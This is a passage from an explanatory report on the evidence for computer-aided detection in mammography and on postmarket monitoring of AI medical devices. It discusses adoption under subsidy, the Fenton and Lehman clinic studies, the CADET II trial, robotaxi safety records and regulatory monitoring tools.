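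CAD use then held steady despite several large negative studies and lower fees. In 2007, a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* linked CAD to less accurate screening, and ODS, an Oregon insurer, decided to stop paying for it. ODS reversed the decision after reviewing the literature, according to AuntMinnie's *Oregon CAD flare-up subsides, but questions remain*. By 2015, Medicare paid only about $7 for CAD, though many private insurers still paid more than $20. Keen's surveys found CAD at 91.4% of digital facilities in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016.

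Keen and colleagues suggested that radiologists valued CAD for finding tiny calcium deposits, and that many didn't know about the negative evidence or didn't accept it. Some may also have valued the extra DCIS that CAD seemed to find, since doctors disagree about whether finding it helps women.

The separate fee eventually ended because the subsidised use of CAD had become routine, not because CAD had failed. After the study by Lehman and colleagues appeared, Fenton argued in an editorial that Medicare should stop covering CAD, according to Imaging Technology News (2015). For 2017, the American Medical Association, which maintains American doctors' billing codes, merged CAD into the mammography codes. CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016) explained that clinics now typically performed CAD with mammography, and that the new codes reflected "the current standard of care".

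Medicare then had to decide how much to pay for the combined service. The Association's committee recommended values that would have cut the technical payment by up to half, according to AuntMinnie's *How to prepare for radiology coding changes in 2017* (2016). To avoid disrupting women's access to screening, Medicare proposed to adopt the merged coding but delay the cuts. Clinics would be paid the same with or without CAD, so they had no financial reason to start using it and little reason to remove it.

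The change also made CAD harder to track. *CPT 2017 Updates Mammography Codes, but CMS Does Not* (Aubry and Verhovshek, 2017) explains that the codes cover CAD "when performed", so a clinic uses the same code whether or not it uses CAD. Researchers counted CAD examinations from Medicare claims for 2004 to 2008, but they can no longer do so.

### What wide adoption is worth

The fact that most of a profession uses a product is stronger evidence that the product is useful if a useless one would have been unlikely to spread as widely.

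Suppose that half of 1,000 new products help patients and half do not. A helpful product has a 90% chance of wide adoption, and a useless one has an 80% chance, because insurers pay extra for either. Then 450 helpful products and 400 useless ones become widespread. If we know only that a product is widespread, the chance that it helps is 450 in 850, or about 53%, barely more than the 50% we started with. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

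posterior odds = prior odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.8) = 1 × 1.125

If useless products had only a 10% chance of catching on, the same observation would multiply the odds by nine and raise the probability to 90%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the subsidy weakens the evidence by making useless products more likely to catch on, even if it has no effect on useful ones.

On this reasoning, the years before the subsidy are more informative about CAD. Radiologists could buy it starting in 1998, but three years later they used it on fewer than one in 20 screening mammograms. This is at most mild evidence against the product, since it was new and clinics had to pay for it themselves.

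The same objection applies to continued use. We can expect radiologists to drop a useless tool only if keeping it is more of a burden than dropping it. Once CAD was on the workstation, keeping it required only a brief look at the marks, while dropping it meant giving up a fee, at least until 2017, and accepting some legal risk.

### What a clean record is worth

If a hospital has used a system 10,000 times and seen no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%, assuming the uses are independent. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls below 5% once *p* is greater than about 3 in 10,000. This is an example of the **rule of three**, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* uses without a failure.

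The rule assumes that someone noticed every failure. If staff notice only one failure in 100, the same clean record limits the rate of noticed failures to 0.03% but the true rate only to 3%. The system could have failed 300 times. Staff would be expected to notice about three of those failures, but there would still be a 5% chance that they noticed none.

Missed cancers are hard to notice in the clinic. A woman whose cancer goes undetected leaves with a negative result. She may find a lump months later and go to a different hospital, and the original radiologist may never hear about it. In the data Lehman and colleagues used, 136 of the 271 radiologists had read no examinations linked to a cancer, although they may have read some outside the study. Those 136 could not have learned from these records whether CAD helped them find cancer.

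Even a radiologist with perfect follow-up would struggle to tell whether CAD was helping her. Suppose she reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year, of which 12 show cancer. At 80% sensitivity, she finds between nine and ten of the cancers. If CAD raised her sensitivity to 88%, she would find one more each year. But the number she finds would vary by about three from year to year by chance, so she could use CAD for a decade without being able to detect the improvement.

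A radiologist who reads mammograms with the software would remember its successes. Now and then, it marks a spot she had passed over, she calls the woman back, and a biopsy confirms cancer. When the software doesn't mark a cancer and she misses it too, nothing alerts her that day. Her experience is therefore a biased sample of the software's performance.

Radiologists may also read too much into the software's output. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) told 28 radiologists the frequency of cancer in a group of women, the hit and false-alarm rates of an imaginary CAD system, and its result for a mammogram they could not see, then asked them to estimate the chance of cancer. In one version, 5 in 1,000 women had cancer and the system caught all of them, with false alarms for 5% of healthy women, so a positive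 result meant about a 9% chance of cancer. Across all versions, the radiologists' estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high. Even when the system never missed a cancer and had called the mammogram clear, they gave a chance of cancer above zero. Only three of the 28 were mammography specialists, and in the clinic they would have had an image to look at, so the error may be a different size in practice. But experts who overestimate what a positive result means will probably also overestimate how much the software is helping them.

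Daily use teaches people about effects they can see. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes a survey of 215 breast radiologists about newer AI detection tools, which 47% had adopted. Of those without AI, 59% expected it to reduce recalls, while 35% of users said it had. For biopsies, the figures were 36% and 9%. Yet the two groups had similar views of AI's effect on patient outcomes. The survey compared different people, and users may have differed from non-users from the start. Still, we would expect this pattern if experience corrects radiologists' beliefs about recalls and biopsies, which they see every week, but not about outcomes, which they rarely see.

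### When long use is good evidence

Long use is much better evidence when people can see the failures and know how often the system has been used. The software and its operating conditions must also stay much the same, or the old record describes a different system. Users must be free to stop, because otherwise continued use is not a judgement about the product. Driverless taxis are closer to meeting these requirements than CAD was.

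| Condition | Mammography CAD | Driverless taxis in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | Missed cancers emerge months later, often elsewhere | Crashes leave damage and injuries, and operators must report them to a federal regulator |
| Known number of uses | Medicare claims showed CAD use before the codes merged | Operators log every mile |
| Stable software | Manufacturers released new versions | Operators update the software often |
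| Stable conditions | Clinics moved from film to digital | Operators expand to new cities and faster roads |
| Freedom to stop | Equipment, fees and legal fears favoured keeping it | Passengers can take another car, and regulators can suspend permits |

In 2025, researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January of that year. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles, with a similar result. The researchers work for the company, and the size of the reduction depends on how they estimated the human crash rate. But outsiders can check the crashes against official reports, and the results are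 compared with human driving, whereas simple counts of CAD use never had a meaningful comparison.

Even this record is too short to show that the fleet's death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, calculated in 2016 that showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, given the American rate at the time of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is another application of the rule of three. The fleet's 127 million miles is less than half that distance. The total also combines many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

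Some failures don't cause crashes, so crash statistics don't reveal them. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded the violations.

The freedom to stop using a system also mattered. In October 2023, a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. For CAD, the separate fee ended nearly ten years after the *New England Journal of Medicine* study.

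## The case for outcomes in ordinary practice: the community studies of CAD

Millions of examinations with CAD can't show whether it helped anyone unless somebody compares them with similar examinations without it. Two groups of American researchers made that comparison using records from ordinary clinics, one led by Joshua Fenton and the other by Constance Lehman, a radiologist then at the University of Washington.

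In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton argues that society should hold back broad investment in new medical technologies until "large-sample assessments prove their real-world effectiveness and justify their costs". Elmore and Carney made a milder version of this argument in 2004 in *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*. They pointed out that the retrospective tests behind FDA approval included an unusually large share of cancers and were far from everyday screening. They wanted researchers to keep studying such products after approval, and they were hopeful that CAD would eventually save lives.

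Comparing real clinics has a large advantage over the premarket studies, in which the companies had to assume that radiologists would act on the marks and that earlier diagnoses would follow. Clinic records include the effects of both steps. If radiologists dismiss correct marks or trust wrong ones, the results will reflect it, even if nobody knows the cause. The disadvantage is that clinics decide whether to buy CAD, so the women they screen with it may differ from other women in ways unrelated to the software.

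### Seven clinics before and after CAD

Fenton's 2007 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* covered 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. It included 429,345 screening mammograms from 222,135 women, of whom 2,351 were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. Seven of the facilities installed a CAD system during those years, in every case the ImageChecker.

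At the seven facilities that installed CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after installation, and the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%. Doctors performed 19.7% more biopsies for the same number of screens. The detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 cancers per 1,000 screens. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but with so few cancers, a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

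The group also estimated ROC curves from all 43 facilities, adjusting for differences between patients, radiologists and clinics. The area under the curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without. So if we gave radiologists one mammogram with cancer and one without, they would rank the pair correctly about 87% of the time with CAD and 92% without. The drop suggests that CAD made radiologists less accurate overall, and that they could have found as many cancers with fewer false alarms by lowering their own threshold instead of using CAD.

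Fenton's group estimated that CAD caused 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. This estimate seems to assume that the rise in sensitivity was real. About 5.5 women per 1,000 had cancer, so a rise of 3.6 percentage points would mean about 0.2 additional cancers found per 1,000 women, with 31 extra recalls. The raw detection rates differ by only 0.05 per 1,000, which would mean about 600 recalls per additional cancer. Neither figure is reliable, because the study couldn't establish that CAD had found any additional cancers.

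Ferris Hall, who wrote the accompanying editorial, called the study the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening so far and described its results as surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. CAD's supporters reacted more angrily, objecting that radiologists had used CAD for only 7% of the mammograms and that different radiologists had read the mammograms with and without it.

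### More clinics, and the stage of the cancers

Fenton told Yee that he wanted to check these findings in a larger sample and look at the size and stage of the cancers, which the first study had not done. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) describes the resulting study, in which his group analysed more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities in seven states. Twenty-five of the facilities had installed CAD. The study ran from 1998 to 2006 and used the same consortium of registries as the first, so the two probably share some examinations and are not fully independent.

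The harm was much smaller this time. Specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% at the facilities that installed CAD, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

For the other results, the group used odds ratios adjusted for age, breast density, hormone therapy and other differences. Cancers found at screening are rare enough that the odds ratio for detection is almost the same as a ratio of rates, so 1.20 would mean about 20% more cancers found. The odds ratio was 1.01. In the raw figures, detection had dropped from 3.6 to 3.2 per 1,000, but the adjustment removed the drop, so it was probably due more to who came for screening, and when, than to the software. Invasive cancers were no more likely to be at stage I, the earliest invasive stage (odds ratio 0.97), or to measure 15 mm or less (0.92).

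The third study, from 2013, is more favourable to CAD. Fenton's group used Medicare records of 409,459 mammograms from 163,099 women aged 67 to 89. Yee reports that the total incidence of invasive cancer was the same with and without CAD, but women screened at sites with CAD had slightly higher odds of a stage I diagnosis (odds ratio 1.06) and lower odds of a diagnosis at stages II to IV (0.92). We would expect this pattern if CAD brought some diagnoses forward, but we might also see it if the clinics that bought CAD were better at screening in other ways.

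The same women had higher odds of a biopsy (1.10) and of a DCIS diagnosis (1.17). Fierce Healthcare's *Mammo plus CAD increases cancer detection at cost of more false positives* quotes Fenton's conclusion that nobody yet knew whether the benefits outweighed the harms for the average woman on Medicare.

### The digital study and what its null result excludes

Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. They compared 495,818 examinations that radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. The table shows the raw results alongside those of Fenton's two studies of clinics. In each pair, the first figure is without CAD and the second is with it.

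| | Fenton, 2007 | Fenton, 2011 | Lehman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of mammogram | Mostly film | Film | Digital |
| Comparison | Same clinics, before and after | Same clinics, before and after | Examinations in the same years |
| Women with cancer in the CAD group | 156 | 1,013 | 2,520 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4%, 84.0% | No significant change | 87.3%, 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2%, 87.2% | 91.9%, 91.4% | 91.4%, 91.6% |
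| Recall rate | 10.1%, 13.2% | 8.4%, 8.9% | 9.1%, 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15, 4.20 | 3.6, 3.2 | 4.1, 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98, 2.63 | 2.8, 2.3 | 3.05, 2.91 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.17, 1.57 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.95, 1.19 |

A finding of no difference is more informative when the estimate is precise. Lehman and colleagues estimated the adjusted odds ratio for detection at 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.15. If radiologists without CAD find 4.1 cancers per 1,000, those with it probably find between 3.4 and 4.7.

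CAD's supporters had claimed a gain of 20%, which would be a detection rate of 4.9 per 1,000, outside Lehman's interval. One source of the claim was a 2001 study by Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey. According to *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008), they screened 12,860 women at a centre in Texas and found almost 20% more cancers with CAD. At ordinary detection rates, screening would find about 50 cancers in a group of that size, so the 20% gain would be about eight women. A gain of 10%, or four additional cancers per 10,000 women, is inside the interval, so Lehman's study can't exclude it.

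A gain that small has to be weighed against the cost of CAD, which Lehman and colleagues put at more than $400 million a year. They based that figure on the FDA's count of 38.8 million mammograms a year in the United States. In their data, 80% of mammograms were for screening, and by 2012 radiologists read 83% of screening examinations digitally with CAD. Applied to the FDA's count, those shares give about 26 million examinations a year, so $400 million is about $15.50 for each, which is between Medicare's fee and what many private insurers paid.

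At that price, each additional cancer found would cost about $25,000 if CAD raised detection by 15%, and about $75,000 if it raised detection by 5%, not counting further tests. Some people would consider that reasonable if the additional cancers were dangerous. But insurers were paying for a gain that nobody had shown in ordinary clinics.

Fenton's group had estimated a higher national cost in 2007, $550 million, because they included the tests that follow additional recalls. Lehman's data showed no additional recalls.

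### Would earlier diagnosis have shown up?

Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist at the University of Chicago, objected that a detection rate is the wrong thing to measure. *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) reports his argument, which uses a simple model. In the model, 100 women develop a cancer visible on a mammogram each year. Radiologists miss 20 of these cancers and find them at the next year's screen. CAD then halves the number they miss.

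| | New cancers | Left from last year | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Each later year | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The number of cancers found rises for one year and then returns to 100, because fewer cancers remain from earlier years. Yet ten women a year now get their diagnosis a year sooner, which is the purpose of screening. A study that averages several years of CAD use would find almost no change in the detection rate and might wrongly conclude that CAD does nothing.

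Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, found a similar problem with sensitivity. Suppose a centre finds 800 cancers a year, and another 200 women receive a diagnosis within a year of a clear result. Its measured sensitivity is 80%. CAD then helps it find 100 more cancers that it would otherwise have found at a later screen. Measured sensitivity rises only to 81.8% (900 out of 1,100), although the centre has found 12.5% more cancers. The gain looks small because the original 80% does not include those 100 cancers as misses. Including them would lower it to 72.7% (800 out of 1,100).

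The arithmetic is right in both cases, and it limits what the community studies can show. On Nishikawa's assumptions, a 20% increase in detection would not have lasted, so ruling out such an increase is weaker evidence against CAD than it first appears. The objection also applies to Lehman's study, even though that study compared examinations from the same years, because only 3% of the examinations were first mammograms and most of the women had been screened a year or two earlier.

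But a real benefit should still be detectable. If CAD brings diagnoses forward by a year, the cancers should be smaller and at an earlier stage when doctors find them, and Nishikawa himself recommended measuring size and stage. Fenton's 2011 study did so and found no improvement, while his 2013 study found a small one. Better reading should also reduce the number of interval cancers, because some missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screen. Lehman and colleagues found 0.76 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.62 without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.14 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.50), so a reduction of more than about 13% is unlikely.

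Levman goes further and concludes that CAD was helping radiologists. His calculation shows only that the studies could have missed a benefit. His evidence that there was a benefit is the rise in DCIS, which can be interpreted in more than one way.

### Studies with better results for CAD

Nishikawa preferred sequential studies, in which a radiologist reads each mammogram alone and then again with CAD's marks. In his pooled analysis of seven such studies, CAD increased the number of cancers found by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%. If about 5% of recalled women have cancer, as in these studies, that is about 27 additional recalls per additional cancer found. This is far fewer than Fenton's 157, and many women would accept that tradeoff.

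Nishikawa acknowledged the usual weakness of this design, that a careless first reading makes CAD look more useful than it is. But radiologists may also read more carefully than usual because they don't want the software to embarrass them in a published study, and that would make CAD look less useful than it is. Nobody can tell from the published studies which happened.

In 2008, Matthew Gromet of Charlotte Radiology in North Carolina published a direct reply to Fenton's first study. His practice had used two readers per mammogram until 2003 and then switched to one reader with CAD. The same nine radiologists read the mammograms in both periods, 231,221 in all. Yee gives these results:

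| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| After the second reader | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

Sensitivity rose from 81.4% to 90.4%, but the detection rate rose by only 2%. The comparison of sensitivities favours CAD because the second reader in the earlier period exposed some of the first reader's misses, about 0.34 cancers per 1,000, and the later period had no second reader. If none of those cancers would otherwise have surfaced within a year, the first reader's sensitivity, measured the same way as CAD's, would have been about 87%. The gain would then be about three percentage points, at a practice where each radiologist read more than 9,000 mammograms a year.

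Two reviews from 2008 pooled the existing research. Analysts at ECRI Institute combined seven studies covering 392,015 women. One of the analysts, Meredith Noble, told DOTmed that CAD catches some cancers that a single radiologist would have missed. The other review, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, covered ten studies that compared one reader using CAD to one reader alone, and seventeen that compared two readers to one. According to Lehman and colleagues, it found that CAD significantly increased recalls but did not significantly improve detection.

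*Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008), a conference summary of the same work, found better evidence that a second human reader increases detection than that CAD does. Recalls fell when someone also settled the cases on which the two readers disagreed. However, the effect on recalls varied considerably between studies, and Nishikawa argued that both reviews were invalid because they mixed sequential studies with before-and-after ones.

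### The British trial

The best single piece of evidence for CAD is CADET II, a randomised British trial led by Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the trial, which tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. The researchers assigned 31,057 women to have their mammograms read by one reader with CAD, by two readers, or in both ways.

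One reader with CAD found 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.1, according to NEJM Clinician. Together, the two methods found 8.0, so each missed about one cancer per 1,000 women that the other caught.

This result and Fenton's answer different questions. British clinics wanted to know whether software could replace one of their two readers, which Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) treat as a question in its own right in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. American clinics wanted to know whether a single reader would do better with software. CADET II could not answer this because it had no group of women whose mammograms went to one reader without CAD.

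The trial still bears indirectly on the American question. Double reading raises detection by 4% to 13% compared with single reading, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*. If one reader with CAD is as good as two readers, CAD should improve on a single reader by about that much. This assumes that the second reader added the usual amount in this trial and that American radiologists use CAD as the British trial readers did. But a gain of that size is also within Lehman's confidence interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The trial is a good reason to think that CAD can modestly help a single reader under trial conditions.

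### Old software, inexperienced users and different women

Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, complained that Fenton's 2011 study used data from 1998 to 2006, when the technology was much worse. He says in Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* that he finds it hard to believe current CAD doesn't benefit the average radiologist. His complaint was fair in 2011. Clinics had to scan film into a computer before CAD could analyse it, and Fenton's group agreed that scanning could add noise and make the software perform worse. Lehman's study avoided that problem by using only digital mammograms, and the result hardly changed.

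Even so, Lehman's newest data were six years old when her study appeared. Researchers have to wait for clinics to adopt a product, for enough cancers to occur and for registries to record them, and by then the company will have released a new version. Supporters can therefore make Linver's complaint about almost any outcome study. After several negative results, though, it seems fair to ask them for evidence that the new version is better.

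The small number of cancers was a serious weakness of the 2007 study. Only 156 women had cancer after the seven clinics adopted CAD, and about 25 of them had negative mammograms. Fenton's group acknowledged this weakness and estimated that a proper test of sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them with CAD. Their finding on specificity was much more secure because it came from more than 31,000 women without cancer. The later studies, with 1,013 and 2,520 cancers in the CAD groups, largely resolve the problem.

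Inexperience with CAD is harder to rule out as an explanation. The radiologists in Gromet's study had used CAD on an average of 13,201 mammograms, compared with 821 for those in Fenton's first study. Fenton's group left out the first three months at each clinic and got similar results. Lehman's group left out each radiologist's first year and again found no difference, but that is the year in which Nishikawa's model predicts a rise in detection. The CAD users in Lehman's study also averaged only about 2,600 examinations with CAD during the study. Very experienced, high-volume readers may benefit from CAD even though the average American radiologist did not.

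In 2007, Fenton's group partly addressed the differences between clinics by comparing the same seven clinics before and after they installed CAD. Specificity at those clinics fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, well below the 89.2% at the 36 clinics that never bought CAD. The seven had started with higher specificity than the 36, so a drift back towards the average might explain some of the fall, but not all of it.

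Lehman's two groups of women were similar in age and family history, but 73% of the CAD group had had a mammogram about a year earlier, compared with 58% of the other group. Radiologists find cancer less reliably in women who were screened recently, because the cancers have had less time to grow. In Fenton's first study, sensitivity was 77% when the previous mammogram was about a year old and 88% when it was about two years old. This difference in screening may explain some of the two-point deficit in CAD's raw sensitivity. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for it and still found no sign of an advantage for CAD (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.60 to 1.10).

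They also conceded that radiologists might have saved CAD for difficult mammograms. That seems unlikely to explain much, since six of the seven clinics in Fenton's first study used CAD on every screening mammogram once they had it.

Some people blamed the users. Bonnie Rush, a breast imaging consultant in San Diego, told Yee that some radiologists look at CAD's marks before the images, which is the wrong order and may lead to unnecessary biopsies. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh worried that radiologists had become complacent about subtle masses, which CAD marks less reliably than calcium deposits. Fenton agreed that doctors in daily practice might not be using CAD effectively, and Lehman and colleagues thought training might help.

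Even if all these explanations, which a later section examines, are correct, they don't show that CAD was beneficial as clinics used it. A woman whose radiologist misuses the software doesn't benefit from what it could have done if used correctly. Misuse does matter to a company deciding whether to redesign the product, or to a hospital willing to train its staff and check their results.

### Adding little and doing harm

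The evidence that CAD added little is fairly strong. The finding held for film and digital mammograms, in comparisons of clinics with their own past and with other clinics, and in samples large enough to exclude the biggest gains that supporters had claimed. The studies don't rule out a gain in detection of perhaps 10%, or a slightly earlier stage at diagnosis in older women. None followed women long enough to count deaths, which Nishikawa thought would take 10 to 20 years.

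The evidence that CAD did harm is weaker, and it became less consistent as the studies got larger. The recall rate rose by 3.1 percentage points in Fenton's first study and by 0.5 in his second, and in Lehman's it was slightly lower with CAD. Perhaps the newer software placed fewer false marks, or radiologists got better at ignoring them, or the first seven clinics were unusual. In any case, we can't take the 19.7% rise in biopsies as typical of CAD.

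The most alarming result comes from the 107 radiologists in Lehman's study who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, but they read only 45,990 examinations without CAD, compared with 337,572 with it. That is about 430 unaided examinations each, or about two cancers per radiologist at five cancers per 1,000 examinations. They also tended to work with CAD at some sites and without it at others, so differences between the sites and their patients could account for part of the gap.

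Lehman and colleagues wrote that this was a subgroup analysis and should be interpreted with caution. They were less cautious in the abstract, where they concluded that CAD "may result in missed cancers", and the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) carried the same warning under its headline. The area under the ROC curve was smaller with CAD in both Fenton's first study and Lehman's, which gives the warning some support. However, neither the drop in sensitivity nor the rise in interval cancers was statistically significant across all the radiologists in Lehman's study. CAD may have caused some radiologists to miss cancers, but this evidence is not enough to show that it did.

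Increased detection of DCIS is the most consistent effect of CAD, and people disagree about whether it is a harm. Lehman's study found about two more cases for every 10,000 women, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.39 and a confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.87. Levman regards such a shift as a success because doctors are catching cancer before it becomes invasive. If he is right, screening with CAD should lead to fewer invasive cancers in later years, but these studies followed women for only about a year after each screen. Fenton told Yee that the answer probably depends on age. Doctors can be more confident that treating DCIS will prevent an invasive cancer in a woman in her 40s, while it is questionable whether treatment will help a woman of 80 at all.

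## The case for monitoring after deployment

By the time the community studies of CAD were published, clinics were often using newer software than the versions they tested. People who favour monitoring conclude that no single study can settle whether a system is safe, since the system and its surroundings will have changed before the results arrive. They would release a product on modest evidence, watch it closely, and correct or withdraw it if it does badly.

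CAD kept changing after approval. The FDA's record for the ImageChecker lists 26 supplements to the original approval, which are applications to change the product, its labelling or the conditions of its approval. Newer devices can also change without their makers doing anything, for example when another firm updates the language model a device is built on. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists such updates among the changes that the FDA wants manufacturers to detect.

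A model can become less reliable when the patients change, even if the software does not. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the model was raising false alarms. Staff watching the alerts could see a problem that a study from 2019 could not have revealed.

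There are also too many products to study one by one. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. A year later the total was above 1,600, according to a Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). That is almost five new devices a week, and Lehman's study of one type of product needed 625,625 examinations.

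Some regulators, safety organisations and patients support versions of this view. Troy Tazbaz, then head of the FDA's digital health centre, told an advisory committee that the agency wanted to consider generative AI devices over their whole life cycle, according to RAPS. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, argues that a device can do very well in premarket tests but behave quite differently in another hospital with other patients. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, told the FDA that for patients "approval is not the finish line — it is the starting line", according to MedTech Dive. Device companies are more divided, since many want to update their products quickly but oppose new monitoring requirements. Some developers of general-purpose AI make a similar case for gradual release, which is discussed in a later section.

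### What each instrument can detect

The oldest monitoring tool is the incident report. American manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause either if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while individual doctors and patients can choose to report. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

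These reports work well for failures that are sudden, visible and easy to trace to the device, such as a pump that delivers the wrong dose. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how often people used the device without trouble.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined MAUDE reports on about 950 AI devices in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025). They found roughly one report per device on average, but a handful of products accounted for almost all of them. Most of the other devices therefore had no reports, which could mean that they were safe, that few people used them, or that nobody recognised their errors. They also pointed out that the reporting categories were designed for physical devices and are poorly suited to a model that gets worse as its patients change.

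A recall goes further, because a company or regulator has decided that a fault needs correcting. It need not remove the product, and for software it may just mean an update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This supports monitoring, since premarket review missed these faults and someone found them fairly soon afterwards. But a company can only recall a product for a fault that someone has noticed, so some of the other 890 devices may be no better than CAD was.

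The FDA can also require a post-approval study as a condition of premarket approval. Researchers can use such a study to investigate almost any question, including whether patients benefit, if the agency asks for the right comparison and the company finishes the study. But a company already selling its product has little to gain from finishing a study that might show the product is useless. The FDA has much narrower powers to order studies of devices cleared through the 510(k) route, as most AI devices are.

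In a **predetermined change control plan**, the manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result will count as acceptable. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

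Suppose a maker of CAD software plans to retrain it for new scanners and promises to release only versions that mark at least 85% of cancers on a reserved set of images. This rule would block an update that marked too few cancers, but every version could pass even if the marks had never helped radiologists.

Hospitals can check a device locally by reviewing a sample of its results or by looking for **drift**, a change over time in its inputs, outputs or accuracy. Changes in inputs and outputs are easy to detect. If a device that usually flags 8% of scans starts flagging 14%, a computer can raise an alarm the same week. Accuracy is harder to track because someone has to establish the right answer for each patient, which can take a year or more for a mammogram read as clear.

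The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to actively collect data on how their devices perform and to keep their assessments of benefits and risks up to date. For all but the lowest-risk class, they must also write safety reports at least every year or every two years, depending on the class. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for a death or a public health threat. They must also report significant increases in less serious problems if these could change the balance of benefit and risk, which could in principle include a rise in false alarms.

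The EU's AI Act adds a duty to monitor high-risk AI systems throughout their lifetime. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2027 as the start date for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed pushing that date back as far as August 2028.

### The FDA's proposed trade

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about devices that produce text, images or other content. In it, the agency asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if monitoring is strong, MedTech Dive reports. The paper is not a policy or a draft of one.

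This trade suits generative AI devices because users can type anything into them and may get different answers to the same question on different days, so no premarket test can cover all their uses. The paper still recommends requiring tests before release, scaled to how independently the device acts and how badly a mistake could hurt someone. After release, the manufacturer might repeat the benchmark tests, have clinicians review samples of the device's work and watch for declining performance.

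These methods miss different problems. Repeating a benchmark shows whether an update has made the device worse, but not whether the hospital's patients have changed, since the test questions stay the same. Reviewing samples can reveal mistakes that a clinician recognises, but if the device misses a disease that the clinician can't see either, the clinician will mark its answer as correct.

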